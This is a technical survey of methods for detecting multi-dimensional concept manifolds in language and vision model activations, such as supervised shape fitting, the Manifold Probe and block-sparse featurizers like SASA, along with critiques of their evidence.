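A stress of 0 means a perfect match, and the candidate with the lowest stress fits best. Tiblias and colleagues compared seven candidates: a line, a semicircle, logarithmic versions of both, two kinds of circle, and a set of equidistant clusters. Their prompts described three people, each with a date, duration or other expression of time, and ended in a cue such as "The first person that took a bus was". They tested instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, and the base versions of three of them.

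The table gives results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with the team's logarithmic scores converted back to stress. The last column shows the stress after they shuffled the labels, which destroys any real relation between labels and activations.

| Labels and question | Best shape | Stress | Stress with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates: who was first? | Circle | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| Dates: who acted in a given season? | Clusters | 0.001 | 0.37 |
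| Durations: what ends first? | Logarithmic line | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| Frequencies: who does it more often? | Logarithmic line | 0.02 | 0.59 |
| Historical events: who is oldest? | Semicircle | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| Times of day: who was last? | Circle | 0.28 | 0.37 |

For each of the first five rows, the same shape fitted best in all five instruction-tuned models. The shape depends on the question, since the same dates form a circle in one of the first two rows and clusters in the other. In a separate test on 2,000 prompts about cities, a sphere fitted better than a flat map in all three models tested.

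One candidate shape always ranks first, even if none of them fits. In the last row, for example, the circle for times of day fits only slightly better than it does with shuffled labels. Tiblias and colleagues found a clear circle at the token for the time itself but no well-organised shape at the end of the prompt.

The margins between candidates are often small. When the team repeatedly resampled the data for dates in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the average stress was about 0.10 for the circle, 0.12 for the semicircle and 0.16 for the line. Under cross-validation, the best shape was usually not significantly better than the next one to three. The team then used 500 bootstrap samples, which are random redraws of the same data, and the best shape differed significantly from every alternative on all tasks but one. However, if every redraw counts as a separate observation, enough of them will make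 almost any consistent difference significant. The ranking is stable for this dataset, but the best shape may be only slightly better than the second. For the base version of Gemma 2 2B, the best shape for dates changed from a semicircle in the preprint to a circle in the published version.

Tiblias and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the fitted subspace by adding noise to just two dimensions of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's first layer, at the date token. Accuracy fell, while noise in a random subspace of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This is good evidence that the subspace matters, but it doesn't show that the circle does, because noise destroys the information in the subspace however the dates are arranged. They report that better fits went with higher accuracy in the three Llama models (rank correlation 0.51). But the correlation pools different tasks, and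 those with clusters have much lower stress than the rest, so it may reflect differences between the tasks.

### The Manifold Probe

Another way to avoid choosing a shape is to divide a concept's range into intervals and train a linear classifier for each one. The classifiers' vectors trace a shape in activation space. A study of how a language model decides where to break a line used probes of this kind. *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields* (Yocum, Allen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a related method, linear field probing, for concepts whose value is itself a function, such as a probability distribution. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) applies linear field probing to Llama-3.2 as the model infers the parameters of a normal distribution from samples in its prompt, and finds that the model's estimates lie on curved manifolds.

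Modell's Manifold Probe searches for the functions of the release date that a linear probe can predict best, whereas an ordinary linear probe predicts the date itself. It then searches for the directions in which the model encodes those functions. The method needs neither intervals nor a candidate shape.

The first regression chooses a function f, a vector w and an offset b to minimise

Σ(f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ₁‖w‖² + λ₂J(f)

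where J(f) penalises functions that are not smooth. On the training data, f must have mean 0 and variance 1, because otherwise f = 0 and w = 0 would be a perfect but useless solution. Once the probe has found f₁, it looks for the next best function f₂ that is uncorrelated with f₁, and so on.

The second regression predicts the activations from each function by choosing u and c to minimise

Σ‖xᵢ − u fₖ(zᵢ) − c‖²

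The solution uₖ is the average of fₖ(z)(x − x̄), where x̄ is the mean activation. The fitted manifold φ(z) is the sum of the terms fₖ(z)uₖ, as in the earlier five-term formula for release dates.

Both regressions are necessary because the best direction for reading a function may differ from the direction in which the model writes it. For example, let two-dimensional activations be x = f(z)(1, 0) + y(1, 1), where y is the value of another concept. The probe w = (1, −1) returns f(z) exactly because it cancels the other concept, but the target concept varies along (1, 0), at 45 degrees to w. The second regression recovers this direction, u = (1, 0), if y is independent of z. If y has variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with f(z), the regression gives (1.5, 0.5) instead. The Manifold Probe therefore depends on the same independence assumption as simple averaging.

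To make f flexible, Modell writes it as a weighted sum of known functions:

f(z) = β₁h₁(z) + β₂h₂(z) + … + β_m h_m(z)

The functions hⱼ are cubic B-splines, smooth bumps that each cover a short part of the range and consist of cubic pieces joined at points called knots. For release dates, Modell used 280 knots over 70 years, or four per year. A function this flexible could fit the noise in the data, so the penalty J(f) = ∫f″(z)² dz, which is zero for a straight line, discourages rapid wiggles. For places, he multiplied splines in the two coordinates, using 40 knots for one and 80 for the other.

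The first regression has an exact solution. Let X be the matrix of activations and H the matrix of spline values, with one row per example and the mean of each column subtracted. For any fixed weights β, the best w is an ordinary ridge regression. Substituting it into the objective leaves a problem in β alone, which is to minimise βᵀMβ subject to βᵀΣβ = 1, where

M = Hᵀ(I − A)H + λ₂S,  A = X(XᵀX + λ₁I)⁻¹Xᵀ,  Σ = HᵀH/n

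The matrix S expresses the smoothness penalty as J(f) = βᵀSβ, and n is the number of examples. Multiplying a list of target values by A gives their ridge predictions from the activations, so I − A keeps the part that the activations fail to predict. The solutions satisfy the generalized eigenvalue problem

Mβ = νΣβ

Each eigenvalue ν is the total loss for its function, the sum of the prediction error and both penalties. The eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue gives f₁, the next gives f₂, and the functions are automatically uncorrelated. Unlike SAE training, solving this eigenproblem cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. Modell prefers to choose λ₁ and λ₂ separately for each function, so he alternates between two regressions, one fitting w with f fixed and the other fitting f with w fixed.

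### Dates and places in Llama 2 7B

Modell used a dataset of 29,503 songs, films and books with their dates, and another of 17,381 US places. He gave Llama 2 7B short strings such as "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody" and recorded the activation at the last token. He used half of each dataset for fitting and the other half for testing.

The most predictable function of the release date was close to the date itself, and its test R² was close to that of an ordinary probe for the year at every layer. For places, the best function was more predictable than either latitude or longitude. Three functions of location were considerably more predictable than all the others. In both datasets, R² rose over the first half of the layers and then levelled off.

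The five rotated functions that roughly separate the decades had test R² values of 0.44, 0.42, 0.39, 0.37 and 0.34 at layer 16. Rotation only mixes the functions, so the original five must have about the same average, 0.39. A linear probe recovers less than half the variance of each decade function. The decades are distinguishable on average, but a single song's activation often predicts its decade poorly.

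These data probably do not satisfy the independence assumption. Musical genres and the mix of songs, films and books change over time, and the strings include the names of artists who were active in particular decades. If the model represents genre separately from date, the fitted manifold will partly reflect genre as well as date. The method also needs a lot of data. Modell estimates that state-of-the-art models might require tens of thousands of examples, and recommends reducing the dimension with PCA first if fewer are available.

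### Steering release years

To find out whether the model uses the manifold, Modell used its points as steering vectors. He fitted a three-dimensional version at each of the 32 layers and chose 1,400 works from the test set, 200 for each decade. Each prompt asked for the year of release. At the last token of the title, he replaced the activation x with

x + 100φ(z)

for 70 target years z, one layer at a time. That makes 2,240 interventions per prompt. He then measured the probability that the model would answer with a year within two years of the target.

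The answers shifted towards the target years, though Modell claims only "some success". The effect was strongest at layer 8 or layer 14, depending on the decade of the work, and fell sharply after layer 15. From layer 20 onwards it was no greater than without steering, probably because the model had already passed the date on to later tokens. The model remained about as likely to answer with a year as it was without steering, except for targets in the 1950s.

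This is evidence that the fitted vectors carry information about dates that the model can use, which a high R² alone would not show. It is weaker evidence about the manifold's curved shape. The vector φ(z) is similar in size to the model's own variation with date, so adding 100φ(z) moves the activation far beyond the manifold. The experiment therefore tests the direction from the manifold's centre to each of its points. Modell did not compare these vectors with a single straight direction for the year, so it is unclear how much the curvature contributed.

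### How labels can impose a geometry

An activation in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct has 3,072 dimensions, and Tiblias and colleagues used at most 500 examples per task. With fewer examples than dimensions, a linear map can usually place the training points on any shape, so they measure stress on activations left out of the fit.

Testing the fit on held-out examples is not enough if the concept has only a few values. Suppose a model gives each day of the week its own direction, perpendicular to the other six, with no circular arrangement. A linear map can send these seven directions to any seven points. It could place the days on a circle, on a line, or on a circle in scrambled order. Each arrangement would fit perfectly, and new sentences about Monday would still land on the point for Monday. This objection does not apply to the circles that Engels and colleagues found, because they plotted them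 without using labels.

Something similar appears to have happened with the question about seasons, which has four possible labels. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, clusters fit best, but six of the seven candidate shapes, including the line, had a stress below 0.002. For questions with two labels, such as warm and cold months, Tiblias and colleagues point out that every shape fits. Shuffling labels across examples does not reveal the problem, because it also destroys the clusters. A better control would swap whole values, such as the labels of all Mondays and all Thursdays, and check that the fit gets worse. One could also fit the map without any dates in March and check whether they fall between February and April. The result for dates is already more secure than the one for seasons, because there are 365 values and some of the test dates will be missing from the training data.

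Tiblias and colleagues acknowledge that the logarithmic line could be an artifact of how the labels are spaced. The durations in the SMDS prompts run from single days through weeks and months to four years, so their spacing is already roughly logarithmic.

The Manifold Probe is less prone to these problems because its second regression returns points in the original activation space, whereas SMDS measures distances after a map that can stretch and compress the activations to fit the candidate. The probe still assumes that the concept varies smoothly with the chosen coordinate, so it would fit a continuous curve through values that the model stores as separate clusters. If the model's representation also depends on something unlabelled, such as how famous a song is, the probe averages over it and returns a curve, even though the representation may be a surface.

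None of these methods can find a concept that nobody has thought to label. Dates, places and colours are easy because people already measure them, but Modell and colleagues note that it is hard to say what the right distance between two emotions is. Probably nobody would have written labelled prompts for the degree of measurement error in scientific text, which Bhalla and colleagues found by regrouping SAE atoms.

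## Learning blocks of directions that switch on together

Block-sparse featurizers reconstruct each activation from a few blocks of directions instead of a few individual directions. An active block can contribute any point in the subspace its directions span, so one block can represent a whole circle. Fitting the featurizer gives the subspace without labels or a regrouping step, and plotting the points inside it shows the shape of the manifold.

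### Sparse choice between blocks, free variation inside them

Suppose the dictionary has G blocks of b directions each. Let D_g be the matrix whose columns are the directions of block g, and z_g the list of its b coefficients. The reconstruction is

x̂ = D₁z₁ + D₂z₂ + … + D_G z_G

Only a few of the z_g can be nonzero, but the numbers inside an active block can take any value. With b = 1, this is an SAE whose coefficients can be negative.

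The rule matches the additive mixture of manifolds. Any one activation involves few manifolds, so few blocks should be active at once, but the coordinates within an active block should not be sparse, because almost every point on a circle, for example, has two non-zero coordinates. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026), which applies the method to models that control robots, explains that if a block's coordinates could switch on separately, the block would split into ordinary atoms and its overall size would no longer measure the presence of one concept.

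The idea is much older than its use on neural networks. Yuan and Lin's group lasso (2006) is a regression method whose penalty makes whole groups of variables enter or leave the model together. Hyvärinen and Hoyer's independent subspace analysis (2000) learned groups of filters from photographs. The combined strength of a group's responses indicated an edge of some orientation, whatever its exact position, much as complex cells in the visual cortex do. Fel and colleagues point out that such models discard the position within the subspace, which a block-sparse featurizer keeps. They also explain that standard manifold-learning algorithms are no substitute because they recover a single manifold, so they would return the joint shape of a sum of several manifolds rather than the separate parts.

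Block sparsity also requires each manifold to fit in a low-dimensional flat subspace. A block of three directions is more than enough for a circle, but it could hold only part of the curve Modell fitted to release dates, which spans at least five dimensions.

### Why the penalty counts blocks

Fel and colleagues derive the rule from a model of how activations arise. In this model, each activation is the sum above plus Gaussian noise of variance σ² in every dimension, and each block has a spike-and-slab prior. The block is off with probability 1 − q, in which case z_g is exactly zero (the spike). Otherwise it is on, and z_g is equally likely to be anywhere in a b-dimensional ball of volume V (the slab).

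The most probable code for a given x minimises the sum of three kinds of terms, each a negative logarithm of a probability or a density:

- the noise contributes ‖x − x̂‖²/(2σ²)
- each inactive block contributes −log(1 − q)
- each active block contributes −log(q/V), wherever its coefficients lie in the ball

Switching a block on therefore adds the same amount, log(V(1 − q)/q), whatever its coefficients. Multiplying everything by σ² and dropping constants leaves

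½‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active blocks), with λ = σ² log(V(1 − q)/q)

The rarer a concept is, the larger the penalty for switching it on. A Gaussian slab adds a ridge penalty on the coefficients of active blocks, and a slab that falls off exponentially with the size of z_g gives the group lasso penalty.

The form of this result is more trustworthy than the value of λ. Fel and colleagues note that V grows as the b-th power of the ball's radius, and conclude that a larger block is justified only if its extra dimensions improve reconstruction. But V depends on the units of the coefficients, and for a small radius it shrinks as b grows. None of their featurizers uses the formula for λ.

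The derivation does not determine the axes inside a block. Rotating a block's directions and adjusting its coefficients to match leaves the contribution D_g z_g unchanged, so a rule that concerns the concept itself must give the same result before and after the rotation. A rotation can carry a vector to any other vector of the same length, so the rule can depend only on the norm ‖z_g‖. The sum of absolute values, which SAEs often use as a penalty, changes under rotation. For example, a point with coordinates (1, 0) in one pair of axes can have coordinates of about (0.71, 0.71) in another, which raises the sum from 1 to about 1.41.

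A ReLU also fails this test because it would confine each block to a cone, as it does a group of SAE atoms, and the arbitrary choice of axes would determine which part of the subspace the cone covered. Block-sparse featurizers therefore let coefficients take either sign. Fel, Kowal and Byun report in Goodfire's blog post on the work, *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, that removing the ReLU mattered in every version they built, and that block sparsity itself mattered more than how they implemented it.

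### Three block-sparse featurizers

Finding the best set of blocks is impractical because, with 256 blocks and four active, there are about 175 million sets to compare for a single activation. Fel and colleagues propose three approximations that each compute the code in one pass.

The vanilla featurizer is the closest to a TopK SAE:

1. Compute candidate coefficients u = Wx + c with a learned matrix W and offset c, and divide them into blocks u_g.
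2. Keep the k blocks with the largest norms ‖u_g‖, and set the others to zero.
3. Decode the result, and adjust W, c and the dictionary to reduce ‖x − x̂‖².

Training also limits the size of each D_g. Otherwise it could double a block's coefficients and halve the lengths of its directions, which would change the selection in step 2 without changing the block's contribution.

The Grassmannian featurizer, named after the mathematical space whose points are subspaces, keeps steps 2 and 3 but has no separate encoder. The directions in each block are perpendicular and of length one, and the candidate coefficients are

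u_g = γ D_gᵀx

where γ is one learned number shared by all blocks. Apart from γ, these are the coordinates of the activation's projection onto the block's subspace, so step 2 selects the k subspaces with the longest projections. Gradient descent slowly spoils the right angles, and a standard procedure restores them every 20 steps. Tying the encoder to the dictionary has a price. As with the Manifold Probe, the best direction for reading a coordinate may differ from the direction in which the network writes it, because other concepts interfere. The vanilla encoder can learn that difference and the Grassmannian one cannot.

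The group-lasso featurizer has a free encoder like the vanilla one, but replaces the fixed number of active blocks with a threshold θ_g that it learns for each block:

z_g = max(1 − θ_g/‖u_g‖, 0) u_g

A block with a norm below its threshold switches off, and any other block shrinks towards zero without changing direction. For example, with u_g = (3, 4) and a threshold of 2, the norm falls from 5 to 3 and the code is (1.8, 2.4). Subtracting 2 from each coordinate separately would give (1, 2), which points about 10 degrees away from u_g and would misplace the point on its manifold. Fel and colleagues add the penalty λΣ‖z_g‖ to the loss only while more blocks are active than they want. They call this a practical device that needs a more principled replacement.

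### Reading a block

An SAE atom gives one number per activation, while a block gives both a strength and a position. Fel and colleagues interpret the strength, which is the norm ‖z_g‖, as they would an atom's activation. For images, they show it as a single-colour heat map over the patches. To get the position, they apply PCA to the contributions D_g z_g from all the activations on which the block fires, and use the resulting coordinates. The first three coordinates set the amounts of red, green and blue in each patch, so patches with similar colours lie close together on the manifold.

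The PCA step is necessary because the learned axes are arbitrary, but the axes it produces may not be individually meaningful either. For example, points that evenly cover a circle vary equally in every direction in the plane, so PCA's choice of axes is arbitrary and only the shape as a whole is informative.

Strength and position are also not fully separate. If a manifold passes close to the origin, as a filled disk centred there does, the norm is almost zero for points near the origin. The featurizer may then treat the concept as absent when it is present with a value in the middle of its range. The reconstruction loss does little to prevent this, because leaving out such a small contribution barely increases the loss.

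### A test with known manifolds

Fel and colleagues built activations from 128 known concepts in a 128-dimensional space to check whether the blocks find the right subspaces. Half the concepts were line segments, and the rest were circles, disks, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls and helices. They centred each shape, scaled it to the same average size, and gave it a random orientation. They made each of the 300,000 training activations by adding one point from each of four concepts, without noise. The dimensions of the concepts' spans sum to about 237, more than the 128 available, so these data require superposition, unlike those of Bhalla and colleagues.

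For each concept, they found the block whose firing best predicted whether the concept was present, and measured the share of the concept's true contribution that this block alone could reconstruct. For the SAE, they used the best-fitting set of atoms for each concept, with as many atoms as the dimension of the concept's span. They used an oracle given the active subspaces as the upper limit.

| Method | Mean R² per concept | After repair |
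|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.99 | |
| Vanilla, Grassmannian and group-lasso featurizers | 0.93 to 0.97 | |
| SMixAE | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| TopK SAE | 0.53 | |
| Mixture of factor analyzers | 0.38 | 0.88 |

SMixAE, which Francel introduced in 2026 to search for manifolds in language models, also uses multi-dimensional units. As Fel and colleagues describe it, the encoder applies a linear map and a leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero, and splits the result among many "experts". Each expert compresses its share to a few coordinates. The method then keeps the experts with the largest norms across a whole batch of activations, so some activations may get more experts than others. Two linear maps, one specific to each expert and one shared by all, turn the remaining coordinates back into an activation.

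Francel had already reported that SMixAE failed on this kind of data. Fel and colleagues raised its score to 0.85 by removing the leaky ReLU and selecting a fixed number of experts for each activation, as the vanilla featurizer does. They made both changes together, so it is unclear which one helped. Selecting a fixed number of experts suits this test in particular, because every activation contains exactly four concepts.

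The mixture of factor analyzers scored lowest because it assigns each activation to one region and so cannot represent a sum. Its score rose to 0.88 when Fel and colleagues picked the few subspaces that best fitted each activation and combined them by least squares. They call this a heuristic because it abandons the model's assumptions about how activations are generated.

The test data match the assumption behind block sparsity. Each activation is a noiseless sum of a fixed number of points, every concept fits in at most three dimensions, and no two concepts tend to occur together. Fel and colleagues also report each method at its best setting from a sweep. For the vanilla featurizer, that was 256 blocks of four directions, with four blocks active. The scores are good evidence that training can solve the problem the prior describes, which was not obvious given how hard exact selection is,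 but they don't show whether a real network's activations have this form.

### Split and merged blocks

*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) independently trained and tested the Grassmannian version on similar data, with 256 blocks of three directions and four blocks active. This version had a mean R² of 0.77, against 0.36 for an SAE with the same number of parameters. Both methods scored lower than in the original test, so the Grassmannian version's advantage over the SAE is better supported than the exact scores.

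They also regrouped the SAE's atoms by firing pattern, which raised its score to 0.65. Good regrouping therefore removes much of the block-sparse featurizer's advantage over a plain SAE. The advantage holds up better when concepts tend to occur together. On a second dataset with such correlations, the best regrouped SAE fell to 0.59, while the block-sparse featurizer stayed at 0.77.

Its remaining errors came largely from splitting concepts across blocks. Depending on the random seed, a concept needed one block, two blocks or more than eight to reach an R² of 0.8, though every concept fitted in a single block for at least one of ten seeds. Changing the number of blocks to 128 or 512 did not reduce the splitting. Allowing more active blocks increased it, and with eight active, no concept stayed in one block.

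Two blocks that split a manifold usually take nearly perpendicular parts of its subspace, whereas SAE atoms often tile the manifold by taking neighbouring stretches of it. Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs of blocks through training. Both blocks began to specialise in the same concept at about the same time, and their subspaces grew more alike for a while before moving apart. Jerpelea and Ananthram suspect that each block learns from the examples on which it fires, which reinforces its differences from the other block until each covers variation that the other misses. They admit that this is only part of an explanation, because two complementary blocks would work best if they fired together, and with four concepts and four active blocks there is rarely room for that.

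Their remedy, Tournament Top-K, changes how training selects blocks:

1. Train normally for about 16 epochs, so that the blocks can begin to specialise.
2. For each activation, go through the blocks from the largest norm to the smallest. Accept a block unless its subspace overlaps that of an accepted block by more than 0.1 on a scale of similarity. If it does, skip it and count a win for the accepted block. Stop after accepting k blocks.
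3. If the overlap between two blocks ever exceeds 0.5, the one with more wins keeps the concept for good, and the other loses every later contest between them.

Two blocks that share a concept can no longer fire together, so each has to reconstruct the whole manifold whenever it fires. Their subspaces become more alike until the overlap passes 0.5 and one of the blocks drops out. The subspaces of blocks with different concepts become less alike. On the correlated data, the share of manifolds that the featurizer recovered well rose from 0.77 to 0.90.

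Blocks can also merge concepts. Jerpelea and Ananthram found up to three separate line segments in one three-dimensional block, which is an efficient way to use spare dimensions. By the criterion of Engels and colleagues, such a block reduces to simpler parts, so a block that uses several dimensions does not necessarily hold a single multi-dimensional concept.

Blocks of different sizes would be the natural solution, but four attempts to train them failed. Larger blocks tend to have larger norms, so they were selected even for line segments. Dividing each norm by the square root of the block's size favoured blocks of one direction instead. The right assignment of concepts to blocks would have given a lower loss, but once a concept was assigned to a block, gradient descent could not move it to another without raising the loss for a long time.

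Chang and Krutsylo (2026), in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, use labels to keep a concept in one block. They start from the vanilla featurizer and a set of images with outlined objects, and initialise one block for each object category with the strongest directions among that category's patches. After some ordinary training, they add two losses. One trains a block to reconstruct the difference between an object's patches and the rest of the image, and the other trains it to fire only on the object. Using labels gives up some of the appeal of an unsupervised method, but responses also became somewhat more concentrated for categories that they left out of the guidance.

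### The Subspace-Aware SAE

Fel and colleagues worked on vision models, and suspect that block sparsity would be a poor match for language. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, developed a similar method for language models at about the same time. Their Subspace-Aware SAE (SASA) has a linear encoder and keeps the blocks with the largest norms, as the vanilla featurizer does. It also tries to learn how many dimensions each block needs. The loss is

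‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ ‖D_g W_g‖_*

where W_g is the part of the encoder that belongs to block g. The product D_g W_g is the matrix that turns an activation into the block's contribution. Its nuclear norm ‖·‖_* is the sum of its singular values, which measure how strongly it acts along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Penalising the sum pushes weak directions towards zero, and the number that remain is roughly the block's dimension.

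The penalty only partly controls the effective dimension of blocks. On synthetic data with blocks of ten directions, it reduced the effective dimension of blocks for one-dimensional concepts from 7.1 to 4.2, which is still far more than one. For eight-dimensional concepts, the effective dimension fell only from 8.1 to 7.9, as it should.

### When splitting is unavoidable

Dalili and Mahdavi also prove a lower bound on the number of atoms that an SAE needs. Let a concept have span dimension m, and consider its points at a distance r from the origin. If the SAE may use at most k atoms for each point, with k smaller than m, then keeping every error below ε requires

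N ≥ C (r/ε)^((m − k)/k)

atoms, where C does not depend on ε. For a circle and one active atom, the exponent is 1, which agrees with the earlier count of atoms. For a six-dimensional concept, halving the error multiplies the bound by 32 with one active atom, by 4 with two, and by 2 with three. With six active atoms the problem disappears, because six directions span the whole subspace.

The growth is exponential only if the concept's points fill at least a patch of the sphere of radius r in their subspace. A circle does this in its plane, but a curve that winds through five dimensions, such as the one for release dates, does not. The number of atoms needed to cover a curve grows only in proportion to 1/ε, however many dimensions it bends through. So the bound is most relevant to concepts with a high intrinsic dimension, while most known examples in language models have an intrinsic dimension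 of one or two.

An SAE with many active atoms may also escape the bound. In a synthetic test, Dalili and Mahdavi mixed concepts with up to 16 dimensions, four at a time, and counted the atoms that accounted for most of each concept's reconstruction. With 64 atoms active, a TopK SAE used about two per dimension, such as 8.1 for a four-dimensional concept and 31.8 for a 16-dimensional one. Non-negative coefficients would explain the factor of two. With 32 active, the count for 16-dimensional concepts rose to 647, and the share of their variance that the SAE explained fell from 93% to 47%. Results for concepts with 12 or fewer dimensions barely changed. SASA covered the 16-dimensional concepts with one or two blocks at either setting.

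As noted earlier, extra atoms on a circle lower the penalty on the sum of the coefficients, and a separate argument extends this to any number of dimensions. Suppose an SAE with this penalty already has m perpendicular atoms that span the subspace exactly. The penalty shrinks every active coefficient by λ, so a point with positive coordinates is reconstructed with an error of (λ, λ, …, λ). A new atom along the diagonal has a dot product of λ√m with that error. Giving this atom a small coefficient therefore reduces the reconstruction loss by more than the added penalty of λ per unit, so the total loss falls. Dalili and Mahdavi do not apply the argument to TopK SAEs, which have no such penalty.

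### What the recovery proof covers

They prove the opposite tendency for SASA. Suppose the activations contain a single concept, spread evenly over a sphere of radius r in an m-dimensional subspace, and only one block may be active at a time. If each block has at least m directions and 0 < λ < r²/m, every solution that minimizes the loss sends almost all the points to the same block, and that block spans exactly the concept's subspace.

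The penalty is essential for keeping the sphere in one block. Every region of the sphere with positive probability varies in all m directions, so two blocks that shared the sphere would both need to cover the whole subspace, and the loss would include the penalty twice. With λ = 0, two such blocks could divide the points between them without reducing accuracy. The splits that Jerpelea and Ananthram observed have a different form, but they also arose under a loss without this penalty.

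The assumptions are far from a real layer, where several concepts are active together and training may not reach the lowest loss. Dalili and Mahdavi leave the extension to sums of concepts for later work. They cite a classical result that guarantees the selection of the right s blocks from a known dictionary if

s < ½(1 + 1/μ)

where μ is the largest cosine between directions in different blocks. Selection there uses an iterative procedure, whereas SASA chooses all its blocks at once. A trained SASA would not meet the condition anyway. With ten active blocks, μ would have to be below 0.053, and in one such model for GPT-2 the median overlap between pairs of frequently active blocks was 0.131. The condition is sufficient and not necessary, so selection may still work well, but the theory does not guarantee it.

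Dalili and Mahdavi argue that learning a subspace should also take less data than learning a tiling. This would save time, because producing activations from Mistral 7B takes about 25 times as long as training SASA on them. By their bounds, the number of examples grows as (r/ε)² for a subspace, and slightly faster than (r/ε)^(m−1) for a tiling with one active atom per point. The bounds therefore show a clear saving when m is above three, but little or no saving for a circle.

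### Results on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B

The experiments on GPT-2 small compared SASA with three kinds of SAE that also keep only the largest coefficients. Each dictionary had 24,576 directions, which SASA arranged in 4,096 blocks of six. SASA used 20 blocks per token, which gave it 120 active coefficients, about as many as the SAEs had.

| Measure | SASA | Best of the three SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Model performance kept after reconstruction | 98.7% | 99.7% |
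| Absorption, first letters | 11.3% | 21.7% |
| Absorption, families of concepts | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy in identifying the member of a family | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 83.2% | 88.4% |

Absorption occurs when the units that normally represent a concept are weak or silent on some inputs, and other units carry the information instead. For example, an atom for words that begin with S might not fire on a particular S word that has its own atom. The first-letter test measures absorption for the letters of the alphabet, and the other test measures it for ten families such as weekdays, countries and colours.

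SASA's main advantage is that one block indicates both the family and its member. Six coefficients from a single block identified the weekday, country or colour much better than six SAE atoms did. With 24 coefficients for each method, the gap narrowed to 95% against 87%. SASA's lower absorption for families is less surprising, because the test compares a whole six-dimensional block with single atoms. The first-letter test is fairer to the SAEs because it scores individual coefficients for every method, but its result depends on the setting. With 60 active coefficients, one of the SAEs did slightly better than SASA.

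SASA was also trained with normalised inputs and learning-rate warmup, while the SAEs had neither. The gap in reconstruction is larger than it looks, because SASA lost 1.3% of the model's performance on this scale, about three to four times as much as the SAEs did.

On Mistral 7B, Dalili and Mahdavi compared SASA with the SAE published by Engels and colleagues. First-letter absorption was 26% with SASA and 66% with the SAE, and SASA's reconstruction was slightly better. The two dictionaries differ in size, training data and number of active coefficients, so block structure may not be the only cause. Dalili and Mahdavi also found 77 SAE atoms that responded to the names of months, compared with eight SASA blocks. The average activations for the 12 months formed a complete ring, in calendar order, inside a single block.

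Some blocks hold more than one such concept. One block in GPT-2 responded to days, months, years and seasons, and each type occupied its own region of the six-dimensional space. We can't tell from the plot alone whether this is a single representation of time or several concepts that share a block. Such mixtures may also explain the lower score for automatic descriptions, because a block with several related meanings is harder to summarise in a sentence.

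To test whether Mistral uses these subspaces, Dalili and Mahdavi edited the activation at a weekday's name in prompts such as "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on". Removing the part of the activation that lay in the weekday block's subspace lowered the total probability of weekday names as the next word from 90% to 45%. Removing the part in another block's subspace lowered it by at most two percentage points. They also tried adding vectors. A vector from the weekday block raised the probability from 5% to 80%, while vectors from other blocks and random vectors of the same size raised it to at most 12%. The results for months were similar. The model uses the subspace to represent that a weekday is involved. Because the experiments measured the total probability of all seven names, they don't show whether the position inside the block determines which day the model predicts.

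## What block-sparse methods found in vision models

Fel and colleagues had to judge their block-sparse featurizers on real networks by indirect measures, because the true manifolds are known only for synthetic data. They used three image models: DINOv3, which learned from images without labels; InceptionV1, an older classifier; and SDXL, which generates images from text. Most of the measurements come from DINOv3, which divides an image into patches. The version they used computes an activation of 768 numbers for each patch.

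### Why reconstruction error cannot rank featurizers

Fel and colleagues trained 288 featurizers on DINOv3's final layer, 96 for each of their three designs. The number of blocks G ranged from 4,096 to 32,768, the block size b from 1 to 32, and the number of active blocks k from 8 to 64. R² rose with G, b and k, so ranking by R² would favour the largest featurizer. Comparing featurizers with the same number of active coefficients is also unfair, because an SAE can use any combination of atoms, while a block-sparse featurizer has to take all the directions in a block together.

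A very high R² may also be unnecessary. Fel and colleagues rounded the activations more and more coarsely and passed them to linear probes trained on the originals. Image classification and segmentation barely got worse until R² fell to about 0.8, while depth estimation needed an R² of about 0.9 to keep 95% of its accuracy. The team took these values as the minimum R² a featurizer has to reach. They are only a rough guide, because rounding spreads its error over all dimensions, whereas a featurizer might lose a rare concept completely.

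Errors of the same size can also affect the model's output differently. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* trained one version of the vanilla featurizer to avoid the errors that most affect a robot's predicted actions. This version had a lower R² than the ordinary one but preserved the predictions better.

### Counting the bits

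Fel and colleagues compared featurizers by minimum description length, the principle that the best explanation of some data is the one that allows the shortest message describing them. The message here has to convey an activation x to within a permitted error δ. Its length in bits is

L(x) = log₂ C(G, k) + L(z) + L(r) + L(D)/N

where C(G, k) is the number of ways to choose k blocks out of G. The four terms are the costs of:

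- naming the active blocks
- giving the coordinates z inside them, where a coordinate with variance σ² costs about ½ log₂(1 + σ²/δ) bits, or two bits if its variance is 15 times δ
- correcting the residual r = x − x̂, by the same formula applied to its variance along each principal component
- sending the dictionary D, once for all N activations

A featurizer that reconstructs badly gains nothing by being simple, because the third term charges for what it misses.

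Blocks make the first term much smaller. Choosing 2 of 100 blocks allows 4,950 possibilities, which takes about 12.3 bits. If each block has three directions, the equivalent SAE has 300 atoms with six active, which allows about 963 billion possibilities and takes about 39.8 bits. At a more realistic size, with 16 of 8,192 three-dimensional blocks active, the choice takes about 164 bits with blocks and 497 bits with the equivalent SAE. Larger blocks also leave a smaller residual, but they need more coordinates, so the total should be lowest at some intermediate size.

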